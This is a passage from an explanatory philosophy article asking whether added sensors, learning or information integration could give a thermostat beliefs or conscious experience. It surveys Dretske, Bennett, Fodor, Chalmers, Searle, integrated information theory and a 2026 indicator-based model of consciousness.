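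| Dreyfus | Skills learned through a body and needs like ours | In principle |
| Penrose | Understanding that depends on physical processes no computer can simulate | Not a computer, but perhaps a device that used the same processes |
| *Antiqua et nova* | A human person with a body and a spiritual soul | No |

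## Dretske, Fodor and Bennett: some additions matter and others do not

Dretske, Fodor and Bennett agree with Searle that a plain thermostat has no beliefs. Unlike him, they think it could gain beliefs from the right addition, even one consisting only of sensors, motors and programs. Each rejects premise 2 by proposing a test to determine which additions matter.

Dretske (2009) defended the principle in his title, *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, although he admitted that he couldn't state it in a way that was true. For him, understanding thought meant having a recipe for it that didn't include thought as an ingredient.

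### Why an indicator can't be mistaken

Dretske's main ingredient for thought is indication, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Smoke indicates fire, and the rings in a stump indicate the tree's age. The bend of a thermostat's strip indicates the temperature because the strip would have bent differently if the temperature had been different.

Indication is also called natural meaning, and it can't be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Colleen's spots mean that she has measles. If the spots turn out to come from an allergy, they never meant measles in this sense. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same whether or not she is ill, and so does the belief that she has measles.

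Suppose someone holds an ice cube against the strip in a warm room, and the heater starts. This time, the bend indicates only that the strip is cold, which it is, so the bend doesn't show that the thermostat wrongly thinks the room is cold. Feser (2010) makes the same point with a doorbell in a discussion of Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986). If a fault makes the bell ring when nobody has pressed the button, the ringing doesn't naturally mean that somebody has. We can call it a mistake only because we gave the bell the function of signalling that someone is at the door.

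Dretske therefore looked for functions that don't come from us, and considered bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets guide them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Southern bacteria have reversed magnets, so one moved to the north swims up and dies. Its magnet could have misrepresented where the safe water is, or it could have correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field, which no longer leads to safe water. Dretske concluded that the magnet's biological function doesn't settle which is right.

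### One sensor and two

A plain thermostat has the same problem. A cold room cools the strip, and the cold strip closes the contact, so we can take the closed contact to be about the room or about the strip. We can't settle which by saying that the contact is about whatever closes it in normal conditions, because the room and the strip are both cold then.

Dretske suggested that a second channel could help. Suppose we add an infrared sensor that measures the temperature of the far wall. Either sensor can put the device into an internal state, R, which starts the heater. The device is in R in all four of these situations:

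| Situation | Strip | Wall sensor | "The strip is cold" | "The room is cold" | "The strip is cold or the wall sensor reads low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room | Cold | Low | True | True | True |
| Cold room, sun on the strip | Warm | Low | False | True | True |
| Cold room, lamp warming the wall | Cold | High | True | True | True |
| Warm room, ice on the strip | Cold | High | True | False | True |

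When the room is cold, R occurs even if the sun warms the strip, and even if the lamp warms the wall and the wall sensor's reading is not low. This gives us a reason to say that R is about the room, and that the device is mistaken when someone puts ice on the strip.

But the statement in the last column is always true, so if R means only that one sensor or the other has responded, the device is never mistaken. Fodor called this kind of difficulty the *disjunction problem*, a disjunction being a statement of the form "A or B". It arises for people too. If both dogs and foxes seen in bad light cause the same state in someone's brain, we need a reason to say that the state means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, rather than "dog or fox" and always right. Adding an ear to the thermostat would not solve the problem, because it would only make the disjunction longer.

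Dretske answered in 1986 that the device might learn. Suppose that by December it also enters R when its camera detects frost on the window, and by January when someone complains. Because the list of triggers keeps growing, no single list describes what R has indicated all winter, but R has indicated a cold room throughout. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that this appeal to learning does not show that misrepresentation is possible. The appeal does assume that R keeps the same meaning all winter. R might instead change its meaning whenever the list grows, or its meaning might be a disjunction of every trigger the device could ever learn.

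A theory can allow for error more easily if it requires less of indication. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider the theory that a belief's content is whatever the belief is positively correlated with. Suppose a thermostat's contact is closed for 380 of the 400 hours when a room is cold and, because of a draught, for 12 of the 600 hours when it is warm. The closed contact is correlated with a cold room, and for those 12 hours it is wrong. But the closed contact is correlated even more closely with a cold strip. Sober and colleagues also identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form the belief that X rather than the belief that X or Y, but thermostats don't evolve by natural selection.

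### What learning could add

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave learning a larger part. He distinguished between what triggers a piece of behaviour and what structures it. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat's heater, but the heater responds to the fall because someone connected the strip to it. On his account, a state becomes a belief through a structuring cause of a particular kind:

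1. A state inside an animal indicates some condition.
2. The animal does better if it behaves in a certain way in that condition.
3. Through learning, the state comes to control the behaviour, and it does so because of what it indicates.
4. The state now has the function of indicating the condition, so it misrepresents if it occurs without it.

For example, a jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, vomits, and then avoids butterflies with those markings. Its visual state now controls what it does because that state indicated something poisonous. If the jay later refuses a harmless butterfly with similar markings, it has made a mistake, and we can explain why without appealing to a designer or an owner.

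A thermostat's strip controls the heater because its bend indicates the temperature, but only because a manufacturer knew this and connected the strip to the heater. Dretske was willing to say that the strip represents the temperature, since that is its function, but he did not think this representation was a belief. Adding an eye and an ear would not change this if a manufacturer connected those too.

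A thermostat that learns is different. Suppose a motion detector in the hall at first has no effect on the heating. Over several weeks, the thermostat records that people usually turn up the dial soon after the detector responds, and then it starts turning on the heater itself when the detector responds. The detector now controls the heater because its signal has indicated that somebody is at home. If a cat sets it off while everyone is away, the thermostat has something like a false belief. If an installer had made the same connection by hand, the device might behave identically, but it would fail Dretske's test.

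One objection is that a designer still decided that the thermostat should learn from people's adjustments to the dial. But the designer didn't decide that this detector should control the heater, and may not have known that the house had a hall. The detector came to control the heater because of what it indicated in this particular house. It is harder to say what the thermostat wants. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that, for Dretske, a belief produces behaviour only together with a desire, and that he used a thermostat to illustrate this. What an animal wants helps to determine what it learns. The thermostat has only a setting and a rule for changing it, and Jonas would say that it wants nothing. So on Dretske's account, the thermostat comes closer to having a belief than a desire.

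Another question is where the belief would be. *Structural Content* (2022) argues that systems that learn carry content in their learned connections, even though they don't use this content explicitly in reasoning. On that view, the detector's signal could mean that somebody is at home, while the learned connection could carry the more general information that people at home want the heating on. Lockery and Stich (1989) criticised Dretske for treating simple systems only as models of full human intentionality. They suggested that there may be several notions of representation, each useful for explaining some intelligent behaviour. A plain thermostat and a learning one might then both represent things, in different senses.

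### Swampman

Dretske's account makes a creature's beliefs depend on its past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by chance, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and appears to recognise Davidson's friends. But Swampman has never learned anything, so on Dretske's account he has no beliefs. Many philosophers find this hard to accept because Swampman's brain is exactly like Davidson's. Davidson himself, however, agreed that Swampman had no thoughts.

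David Papineau, who bases content on natural selection, replied that theories like his are about what beliefs in fact are. Water is H2O, even though we can imagine a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Similarly, if every actual believer has the right kind of history, an imaginary creature without one doesn't refute the theory. Joe Levine suggested a compromise in which Swampman can think about watery substances but not about water, though *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* argues that Levine's conclusion doesn't follow.

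Thermostats raise a more practical version of the problem because we can copy them. Suppose a manufacturer takes the memory of the thermostat that learned to use the hall detector, copies it into a new thermostat, and installs the new one in the same house. The copy behaves in the same way but has never learned anything itself. Dretske could say that its connection still exists because of what the detector indicated, since the original learned the connection and the manufacturer copied it. A thermostat whose memory acquired the same contents through an electrical fault would match Swampman. It would turn on the heater at the right times but fail Dretske's test. If we think this thermostat and the copy are equally good candidates for having beliefs, we should doubt that history matters as much as Dretske thought.

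### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett's test is mainly about what a system does and would do, not how it came to be that way. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he describes a thermostat in two ways. In the first, it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 °F. In the second, its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 °F and opens when it rises to 70 °F. Both descriptions cover the same behaviour, and the second doesn't mention goals or beliefs. Bennett concludes that the description in terms of beliefs and desires is false, although he thinks we can learn something from considering it.

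According to his *unity condition*, a system really has beliefs and desires only if some set of its inputs and outputs meets two requirements:

- On each occasion, the system behaved as it did because it thought this was the way to get a certain kind of goal.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the whole set.

Bennett prefers the mechanical description when both fit because physical explanations rest on principles that apply more widely and can be more precise. We therefore need a justification for talking about beliefs at all. One is that we often don't know the physical explanation. Most of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs were of this kind, but Bennett thinks it would be "a sad day for belief and desire" if we had nothing better. His own justification is that talk of beliefs can reveal what many physically different events have in common.

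Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its claim to beliefs because we discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the claim depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know about it. This also means that Nozick's Martians could know every particle in our bodies without depriving us of beliefs.

Christopher Peacocke objected that Bennett's condition would deny beliefs to a creature that had only one way of catching flies. Bennett answered that this depends on how the creature finds them. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he accepts that the creature has no beliefs about flies. For example, if we learned that a simple mechanism linked a fly's position to the movement of a chameleon's tongue, we would probably say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" But a creature that made the same movement in response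 to many different sights, sounds and smells could still meet the condition.

Dennett's additions give the thermostat this kind of variety. A cold strip, a shivering person, a complaint and a December date in Winnipeg each start the boiler. They belong together because they are all evidence that the room is cold, and they share no physical feature that would explain their common effect.

The device has several mechanisms even though all these signals reach the boiler along one wire. The rule that the boiler starts whenever the wire is live leaves out the inputs, and doesn't explain why such different things all make the wire live. A longer rule could list every input, but it would describe several mechanisms, not one. Bennett treats this as a matter of degree. A system with thousands of mechanisms passes easily, and for many systems with between one and thousands, his verdict is "permissible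 but not very good". A device with four clues would probably be in this middle group. Buying fuel would strengthen its case if it could do so in several ways.

The unity condition also helps us decide which beliefs and desires to ascribe. Suppose we wonder whether the device wants the room to be at 20 °C or wants the people in it to be warm. If it only ran the boiler, we would have little reason to mention the people. But if it sometimes switched on an electric blanket instead, the only thing its actions would have in common is that they warmed somebody.

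We can look for mistakes in a similar way. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* considers an animal that eats flies but sometimes swallows a windblown piece of bark. It might wrongly think the bark is a fly, or rightly think it is catching something small and dark. If it catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have reason to say it wants flies and is mistaken about the bark. Now suppose a thermostat with added sensors ignores its strip whenever the wall sensor conflicts with it. One day the wall sensor fails, and ice on the strip starts the boiler. The device normally uses the strip only as evidence about the room, so we have reason to say it now wrongly believes the room is cold. Bennett's account lets us say this without the history of learning that Dretske requires.

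Bennett does need some history to explain why beliefs help us to predict behaviour. He has to say why we should expect an animal that has got food by running and climbing to dig when digging would get it food. He answers that evolution may have given the animal many mechanisms because they all helped its ancestors to get food, or that the animal may have learned which movements bring food. He sets aside special creation, but remarks that one form of it would also explain this. A thermostat's designer is a creator of this kind if he chooses each mechanism because it helps to keep people warm.

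### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), Fodor tried to say which things have mental representations. Silvers, in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989), says Fodor was answering the objection that his theory gave no good reason to deny that even paper clips have them.

Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, sets out Fodor's answer in detail. A property is *nomic* if some scientific law applies to things because they have it. Light intensity is nomic, and a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims away from bright light, responds only to nomic properties. So does a thermostat, since temperature is nomic. But people also respond to properties that aren't nomic, such as being a crumpled shirt. Many laws apply to a crumpled shirt because of its weight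 or chemical composition, but none applies because it is a crumpled shirt.

According to Fodor, the fact that a shirt is crumpled can explain why Fred irons it because light from the shirt affects Fred's senses in accordance with physical laws, and Fred infers from the resulting states that he is looking at a crumpled shirt. There may be a law about what people do when they *think* they see a crumpled shirt, even if there is none about what they do when they see one. Fodor concludes that a creature has mental representations if it can respond to properties that aren't nomic, meaning properties that don't figure in laws. Campbell thinks Fodor is also committed to saying that only such creatures have mental representations.

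More thermometers would not help a thermostat pass this test, because they would all respond to temperature, but the ability to choose a fuel dealer might. No law of nature applies to a firm because it is the cheapest reliable dealer in Winnipeg, so a device that identified this firm from prices and delivery records would be responding to a non-nomic property. It is less clear whether the ability to recognize shivering people would help. Campbell considers a machine that usually detects crumpled shirts by their typical physical features, and suggests that Fodor would say it is really responding to those features. Image-recognition programs can now do this sort of thing with photographs.

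Campbell's main objection is that the same could be true of Fred. If physical properties of the light explain how Fred came to be in the state that made him iron the shirt, we don't need to mention that it was a crumpled shirt. To make this clearer, Campbell imagines that Fred sees an accident and calls for help. If Fred had seen a convincing Hollywood stunt instead, he would have done the same, and for the same reason. He called because he represented the event as an accident, whether or not it was one.

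This makes the test hard to apply. A paramecium usually swims away from sunlight. We could say that it responds to the sun, which isn't a nomic property, and that it makes a mistake when it swims away from a lamp. Campbell argues that we could rule this out only if we already knew whether the paramecium represents anything.

Fodor offered some signs that a creature is responding to more than physical properties. One is that creatures with different information respond differently to the same stimulus. By this standard, a learning thermostat does better than a paramecium, because identical devices in two houses may come to respond differently to movement in the hall. But Fodor offered these only as signs, and Silvers argues that Fodor's distinction has counterexamples.

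Tyler Burge proposed another test in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), for perception rather than belief. He argued that a perceptual system must have constancies, meaning that it can represent something as the same even when the signals from that thing change a great deal. For example, a white page looks white at both noon and dusk, although it reflects much less light at dusk. Altschul (2015) explains that Burge is committed to saying that the same type of perceptual state may be accurate in one context and inaccurate in another. A plain thermostat has no constancies, because it responds to the temperature of its strip whatever the cause. If it used an added light sensor to correct for sunshine warming the strip, it could respond in the same way to the same room temperature even when the strip's temperature differed. This would be at least a step towards constancy, though Burge could reply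 that the device was only combining two signals.

### Whether the signals mean anything to the device

Searle would say that none of these additions gives a device any understanding. If the man from the Chinese room worked inside the learning thermostat, after a few weeks he would find a new rule in his book telling him to start the boiler whenever a certain card arrived. The rule would be there because the card had usually arrived when somebody was at home, but he would not know that.

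Dretske and Fodor can answer that the card needn't mean anything to the man, because he isn't the one who is supposed to have the belief. If a signal could have meaning only when someone inside understood it, that person's understanding would need further signals, with someone else to understand them, and so on. So some state must have meaning without anyone inside to interpret it. Searle can accept this, because he doesn't think people have interpreters inside them either. His complaint against the learning thermostat therefore depends on his connection principle, which ties meaning to consciousness, or on some other reason to think the thermostat has the wrong causal powers.

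Searle has a separate objection to Dretske's use of functions. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argued that nature contains causes but no functions. The heart causes blood to circulate, but we call this its function only because we value survival. If so, it depends on an observer whether the motion detector has the function of indicating that somebody is at home, and whether it has made a mistake.

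The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that theories based on functions treat the relevant norms as descriptive. Dretske can therefore say that the detector's signal came to control the heater because it used to occur when somebody was at home, and that nobody is at home when the cat sets it off. Both are facts that don't depend on what anyone values. But Searle can still ask why a signal that occurs without the condition that explains its role is *wrong* about anything, and not just unusual.

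### Four devices and four tests

In this table, the many-sensor thermostat has connections that its manufacturer made, and the learning thermostat is the one that came to use the hall detector. The robot is a household one that can learn, move about and pursue its goals in many ways.

| Test | Plain thermostat | Many-sensor thermostat | Learning thermostat | General-purpose robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
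| Dretske: an indicator controls behaviour because the device learned to use what it indicates | Fails, because a manufacturer connected the strip | Fails, because a manufacturer connected every sensor | Passes for the hall detector, but it is doubtful that the device has desires | Passes for the signals it has learned to use, with the same doubt about desires |
| Bennett: no single mechanical generalisation covers the behaviour | Fails | Fails if it only has more thermometers, but passes to some degree with an eye, an ear and several ways to buy fuel | One learned clue makes little difference, but many varied clues would count | Passes |
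| Fodor: it responds to properties that aren't nomic | Fails | Passes if it works out which fuel dealer is cheapest and reliable, but an eye alone is a doubtful case | Doubtful, because the detector may respond only to movement | Passes if it infers that something is, for example, a crumpled shirt |
| Burge: it has perceptual constancies (a test for perception only) | Fails | Might pass if it allows for changes such as sunshine on the strip | The same, since learning alone isn't enough | Passes if its vision has constancies |

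## Whether a thermostat could have experience

A thermostat that failed all of Dretske's, Bennett's and Fodor's tests for beliefs and other representations might still feel something, if feeling requires less than believing does. A newborn baby, for example, can presumably be in pain without having any beliefs about the pain. Even Searle's connection principle, on which beliefs require consciousness, allows for consciousness without beliefs.

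Chalmers has taken the possibility that a thermostat has experience more seriously than most. He asked whether it might have something much simpler than thought, like a brief flash of experience with no concepts attached. He wrote that he "would not claim that a thermostat can think", and that it would have no intelligence or self-awareness.

### From humans down to thermostats

Chalmers first raised the question in 1994, in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. Lloyd had offered a small connectionist network, whose linked units pass signals to one another, as a model of conscious experience. Chalmers replied that if a network with five units could model conscious experience, one with a single unit should teach us something too, and that a thermostat already registers the difference between hot and cold. He recalls in his list of *very old papers* that most people thought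 he was joking.

He made the comparison because he couldn't find a requirement for experience that a thermostat clearly fails. The ability to report an experience is too strong a requirement, since dogs and cats can't do this. The ability to think about one's own experiences also seems too strong, because we see things at the edge of our vision without thinking about seeing them. Complexity alone doesn't explain experience. Living things need complexity to adapt and reproduce, and anyone who says that experience requires complexity should likewise explain why it is needed. The remaining requirement was that a system make distinctions and use them to control what it does.

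In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers applies a speculative theory of information to the thermostat. He counts a physical state as information if its difference from other states affects something else. A thermostat that can heat, cool or do nothing has three such states. According to the theory, information has both a physical and an experiential aspect, so the thermostat would have three simple experiences. Chalmers compares them to seeing only black, only white and only grey, but adds that even this comparison credits the thermostat with far too much.

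To make this seem less strange, Chalmers starts with humans and moves down to simpler systems. Few people doubt that dogs have experiences, and mice seem to have them too. A mouse can see many differences between things, and each one plausibly affects its experience. Lizards, fish and slugs perceive less, so they presumably experience less. Below them come simple neural networks and finally thermostats. If experience stops somewhere on the way down, Chalmers thinks it must either stop suddenly, in a creature only slightly simpler than one with fairly rich experience, or fade faster than perception does, leaving some animals that perceive a great deal and experience very little. He finds both less natural than the idea that the simplest experience goes with the simplest kind of perception.

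He gives two further reasons. It would be odd if adding one part to a system gave it experience, and he doubts that there could be borderline cases. He also thinks that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, like mass and charge, and the other fundamental features we know of are found everywhere.

Chalmers also answers some objections to the idea. One is that we can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning experience, but he thinks the same will be true of brains once we understand them fully. Another is that we don't put consciousness into a thermostat when we build it, but parents don't add consciousness to a child's brain as a separate ingredient either. Answering these objections gives us no reason to think a thermostat does have experience, so his case depends mostly on the argument that moves down from humans to simpler systems.

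The last step of that descent, from the slug to the thermostat, is the most doubtful. Perception gets simpler from human to slug, but every creature along the way has to keep itself alive, and a thermostat doesn't. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* objects to Chalmers on these grounds, arguing that consciousness is an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living, which most non-living things don't have. Chalmers says he can't see why being alive should matter, since he has argued that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. But that copy would keep the brain's whole organisation, including the parts that regulate a body. The example suggests that the material doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that a thermostat's organisation is enough for consciousness.

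### How far Chalmers commits himself

If all information comes with experience, then experience extends beyond thermostats, since a rock carries information when it expands in the heat and an electron does when it changes state. Chalmers prefers to say that a rock contains systems that have experiences, rather than that the rock itself has them, because we identify a thermostat by how it processes information but don't identify a rock that way. He accepts that this view would be a variety of panpsychism.

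He also describes a more limited version of the theory, in which only some information comes with experience. The information might have to be amplified, so that a small difference has large effects, or it might have to be active, in which case a thermostat in a steady state would feel nothing. He suspects that some limit of this kind exists but that thermostats might still have experience. Another possibility is that they have only "protophenomenal" properties, unfamiliar ingredients from which experience is made.

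Chalmers calls the question of panpsychism "very much open". He is much more confident that experience is something over and above the physical facts. He thinks it more likely than not that the key to consciousness lies outside the theory of information.

On the unlimited version, adding sensors to a thermostat could enrich its experience, because it would make more distinctions. But Chalmers doesn't know what makes several experiences belong to one subject. A thermostat with ten thermometers might have one experience with ten parts, or ten tiny separate experiences. He suspects the answer has to do with whether the information is available to be integrated.

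### Searle's review

Searle (1997) reviewed the book in *Consciousness & the Philosophers* and called panpsychism the most absurd of its results. By his argument about causal powers, anything that causes consciousness must have at least as much power to do so as a brain has, just as a diesel engine needs enough power if it is to drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does. He said that the thermostat on his wall did not have enough structure to be even a remote candidate for consciousness.

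He added that "thermostat" doesn't name a kind of physical object. A strip of two metals can do the job, and so can a tube of mercury, or a person who watches a thermometer and works the furnace. So there is no one thing to look for if we want to know what in a thermostat might cause consciousness. This is a problem only for someone who thinks the material matters. On Chalmers's theory, a metal strip and a tube of mercury with the same three states could have the same three experiences.

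Chalmers and Searle (1997) continued the argument in *'Consciousness and the Philosophers': An Exchange*. Chalmers said that Searle's requirement was true but trivial, because the required powers are just whatever powers produce consciousness. Whether a thermostat has enough structure was the point in dispute. Chalmers also said that he was agnostic about panpsychism and had only explored it. Searle found this astonishing, because Chalmers had included a section in his book on what it is like to be a thermostat and had written that thermostats "are really no different from brains here".

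The book supports Chalmers on this. The remark about brains concerns only whether fully understanding how a system works would reveal any consciousness in it. In a further reply on his website, Chalmers also pointed out that Searle had quoted Chalmers's principle about information but left out a nearby sentence that applies it to "at least some" information. Still, Searle's impression is understandable, because the section gives many more arguments for conscious thermostats than against them.

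Searle also cited evidence that a general anaesthetic or a blow to the head causes loss of consciousness by interfering with certain processes in the brain. Chalmers answered that such facts show which systems we know to be conscious, but give no reason to deny that others are. We can extend Searle's point. An anaesthetised brain still processes some information, for example to regulate the heart, yet the patient feels nothing. So processing information isn't enough to give *the patient* an experience. In the book, Chalmers suggests that this kind of processing might come with experiences that belong to another subject inside the same head. That is consistent, but it means that no patient's report could count against the theory. Chalmers himself finds the idea of many subjects in one brain harder to accept than experience in a thermostat.

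### The photodiode and the camera

In 2004, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory, which gives a more definite account of which information matters. It identifies consciousness with the information that a system has as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately. Tononi and Koch (2015) start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and being one specific experience out of many, and ask what a physical system would need to have them.

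Tononi's simplest example is a photodiode, a light sensor, that beeps when a screen lights up. It distinguishes two states, so it has 1 bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A thermostat that only switches a heater on or off also has 1 bit. A person who sees the lit screen also distinguishes it from a blue screen, a checkerboard and every frame of every film, which takes far more information.

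Tononi concludes that a camera has no experience of the picture it takes, because there is no single thing there to have one. A chip with a million photodiodes can be in 2 to the power 1,000,000 states, which makes a million bits, but each photodiode would respond in exactly the same way if the others weren't there. In a story by Tononi that Scientific American excerpted, Galileo asks what would happen to the picture if someone cut the sensor in two, and his companion answers that the camera would work just as well.

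To find a system's integrated information, we measure how much we can learn about its previous state from its present state. Then we cut the connections between its parts and measure how much we can learn in the same way from each part alone. The integrated information is the amount for the whole system minus the total for the parts.

Suppose a thermostat has two memory cells, A and B, each either on or off and updated once a second. In one design, each cell keeps its own state. In a different design, each cell copies the state the other had a second earlier. At the moment, A is on and B is off.

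| | Each cell keeps its own state | Each cell copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| What both cells together tell us about a second ago | A was on and B was off: 2 bits | A was off and B was on: 2 bits |
| What A alone tells us about A | It was on: 1 bit | Nothing: 0 bits |
| What B alone tells us about B | It was off: 1 bit | Nothing: 0 bits |
| Integrated information | 2 − 2 = 0 bits | 2 − 0 = 2 bits |

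Both designs hold the same amount of information, but only the second is integrated. A larger system can be cut in many ways, and the theory uses the cut that makes the least difference. A camera chip scores zero because we can cut it in two and lose nothing.

A thermostat with a hundred thermometers wired separately to one switch is like the camera. If the same thermometers were connected so that each affected the others, the device could score much higher under the theory. So the counterpart of premise 2 for experience is false under the theory, because connecting the thermometers this way adds something that extra sensors alone do not. Tononi and Koch think brains show the same contrast. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cerebral cortex and looks just as complicated, yet only the cortex seems to give rise to consciousness.

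### What the current version changed

Early versions of the theory counted the photodiode's 1 bit as a minimal amount of consciousness. Later versions, including the main current one from 2023, measure how much a system's state affects its own future as well as how much it reveals about its past, and use the smaller result. A one-way chain from a sensor to a switch now scores zero because the switch does not affect the sensor. The 2023 version also measures information with a different formula. The 2 bits in the table come from the older formula, but under the new one the cells that copy each other still score above zero and the other pair still scores zero.

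Under integrated information theory, a plain thermostat by itself should have zero integrated information, because its metal strip moves the contact but the contact does nothing to the strip. In a thermostat with an anticipator, the strip closes the contact, which sends current through the anticipator's wire and warms the strip. Because the two parts affect each other, the theory might allow this thermostat some very faint experience.

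A better program might not bring a thermostat any closer to having experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the integration has to be physical and not merely functional. A program may combine readings from every room in the house, but under the theory, integration depends on how the circuits in the chip affect one another, and those effects may be the same whichever program is running.

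The current version also includes a rule that when systems overlap, only the one with the highest score is conscious. This avoids the many subjects that worried Chalmers, but it has odd results. According to Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?*, if two people in love communicated so intensely that the couple scored higher than either person, the couple would be conscious and the two individuals would not. Similarly, if an engineer linked two integrated thermostats closely enough, a single larger experience would replace their two smaller ones.

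In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Brette objects to putting consciousness on a numerical scale. He argues that dreaming, being awake and being aware of oneself differ in kind, and that we can't express this by giving each a different number.

### Aaronson's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more damaging objection in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). The physicist Max Tegmark had challenged him to support his doubts with a calculation, and Aaronson chose a circuit that decodes a Reed-Solomon code, the sort of code that lets a CD player recover music from a scratched disc. Each output of the circuit depends on many inputs, so the circuit is hard to split into independent parts. A large enough circuit of this kind would have far more integrated information than a human brain, although it would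 only do simple arithmetic.

Aaronson was willing to accept that a brain is highly integrated. It might be an expander, a network in which every large group of parts has many connections to the rest. But he objected in *Integrated Information Theory* that "not every expander is a brain".

Aaronson published Tononi's 14-page reply, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)", in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the consequence and went further, agreeing that even a flat grid of simple switches, each connected only to its neighbours, would be conscious if it were big enough. A straight cut down the middle breaks about 100 connections in a grid with 100 switches on each side, and about 1,000 in a grid with 1,000 on each side. The grid's integration can therefore keep growing with its size, even though the grid never does anything more interesting.

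The blank wall in the title is part of Tononi's defence. Someone who stares at a blank wall experiences a space with countless places in it, each next to some and far from others, even though the experience seems very simple. Parts of the brain that deal with vision are arranged like grids, and Tononi thinks this may be why we experience space as we do. If so, the idea of a conscious grid is less strange. But even if a grid inside a brain contributes to an experience of space, it doesn't follow that a grid by itself has one.

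According to Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, integrated information theory implies that if a simple grid scores ten times as high as your brain, it has ten times as much consciousness as you. It is hard to know what this would mean, because although a toothache may hurt more than an itch, neither seems to contain more consciousness than the other.

Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, still describes the theory as a failure. He asks theorists to solve what he calls the "pretty-hard problem" of identifying which physical systems are conscious, even if nobody can explain why they are. He admits that there is no consciousness meter to check their answers against.

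Tononi can argue that because his theory gets the cortex and the cerebellum right, we have some reason to trust it over our intuitions about grids. People came to trust thermometers in a similar way, first because the readings matched what they could feel, such as boiling water being hotter than ice, and later to correct touch in doubtful cases. But a few successes inside the human brain are weak support for a claim about grids, and most people would say that the grid in Aaronson's example is clearly not conscious. If someone covered a warehouse wall with enough thermostats, each with a small heater that warmed its neighbours, the theory might rate the wall as more conscious than a person. That seems a better reason to doubt the theory than to believe that the wall is conscious.

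### Thirty-seven indicators

In September 2026 a group that includes Anil Seth and researchers at Google DeepMind took a different approach, which doesn't depend on choosing one theory. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, list 37 indicators, features whose presence or absence is evidence about whether a system is conscious. They sort the indicators into five levels, according to which aspect of a system different theories consider decisive:

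1. Behaviour (nine indicators).
2. Computation, such as having a model of the world or monitoring one's own thinking (seven).
3. The physical pattern of cause and effect inside the system, where they place integrated information theory (seven).
4. The organisation of a living body, including regulating its internal state and being at risk of ceasing to exist (six).
5. The relation between an organism and its surroundings (eight).

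For each level, their model estimates the probability that the system has the organisation that is sufficient for consciousness according to theories at that level. Each indicator raises or lowers this probability. Suppose an indicator appears in 80 percent of systems with the right organisation and 10 percent of systems without it. Finding the indicator multiplies the odds by 8. Failing to find it divides them by 4.5, because it is missing from 20 percent of systems with the right organisation and 90 percent of the others.

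Before counting a level's own indicators, the model gives a system an 80 percent chance of having the organisation for that level if it has the organisation for the level below it in the list, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. The higher figure is not 100 percent because of cases such as a completely paralysed patient, who is conscious but does not show it in behaviour. Finally, the model averages the five probabilities, weighting each level by how likely the user thinks it is to be the decisive one.

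A thermostat triggers two of the 37 indicators, and Chandaria and colleagues say even counting these is charitable. It responds in proportion to what happens, and it performs a kind of homeostatic regulation, meaning it keeps something steady. The model gives it a probability of 0.000. The table shows this alongside their other examples, first with equal weight on every level and then with 40 percent on each of two levels.

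| System | Equal weights | Mostly levels 1 and 2 | Mostly levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, as an optimist sees it | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Invented system with about half the indicators | 0.294 | 0.347 | 0.275 |
| Language model, as a sceptic sees it | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

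Chandaria and colleagues made up the indicators for each example to show how the model works, without measuring any of the systems. They took the strength of each indicator from an earlier model, with some adjustment. They use the human and the thermostat to check the model's face validity, meaning whether it gives sensible answers where we already feel sure of them. They would have taken a result of 0.9 for the thermostat as a sign that something was wrong with the model, so the actual result of 0.000 gives us no new evidence about thermostats.

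The inputs also make this result almost inevitable. With the rates in the example above, a system that starts with odds of 1 to 4 and lacks all seven indicators at a level ends up with odds of about 1 to 150,000. The model treats each missing indicator as separate evidence, given whether the system has that level's organisation. But a device with no model of itself can hardly monitor its own thinking, so the calculation may count some of this evidence twice.

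Chandaria and colleagues write that the thermostat is not conscious "on anyone's weighting", but this covers only people who divide their confidence among the five levels. None of those levels represents the unlimited version of Chalmers's theory, which holds that any difference that makes a difference is enough for consciousness. Integrated information theory appears at level 3, but its supporters would judge a thermostat by how its parts affect one another, not by whether it has a model of itself.

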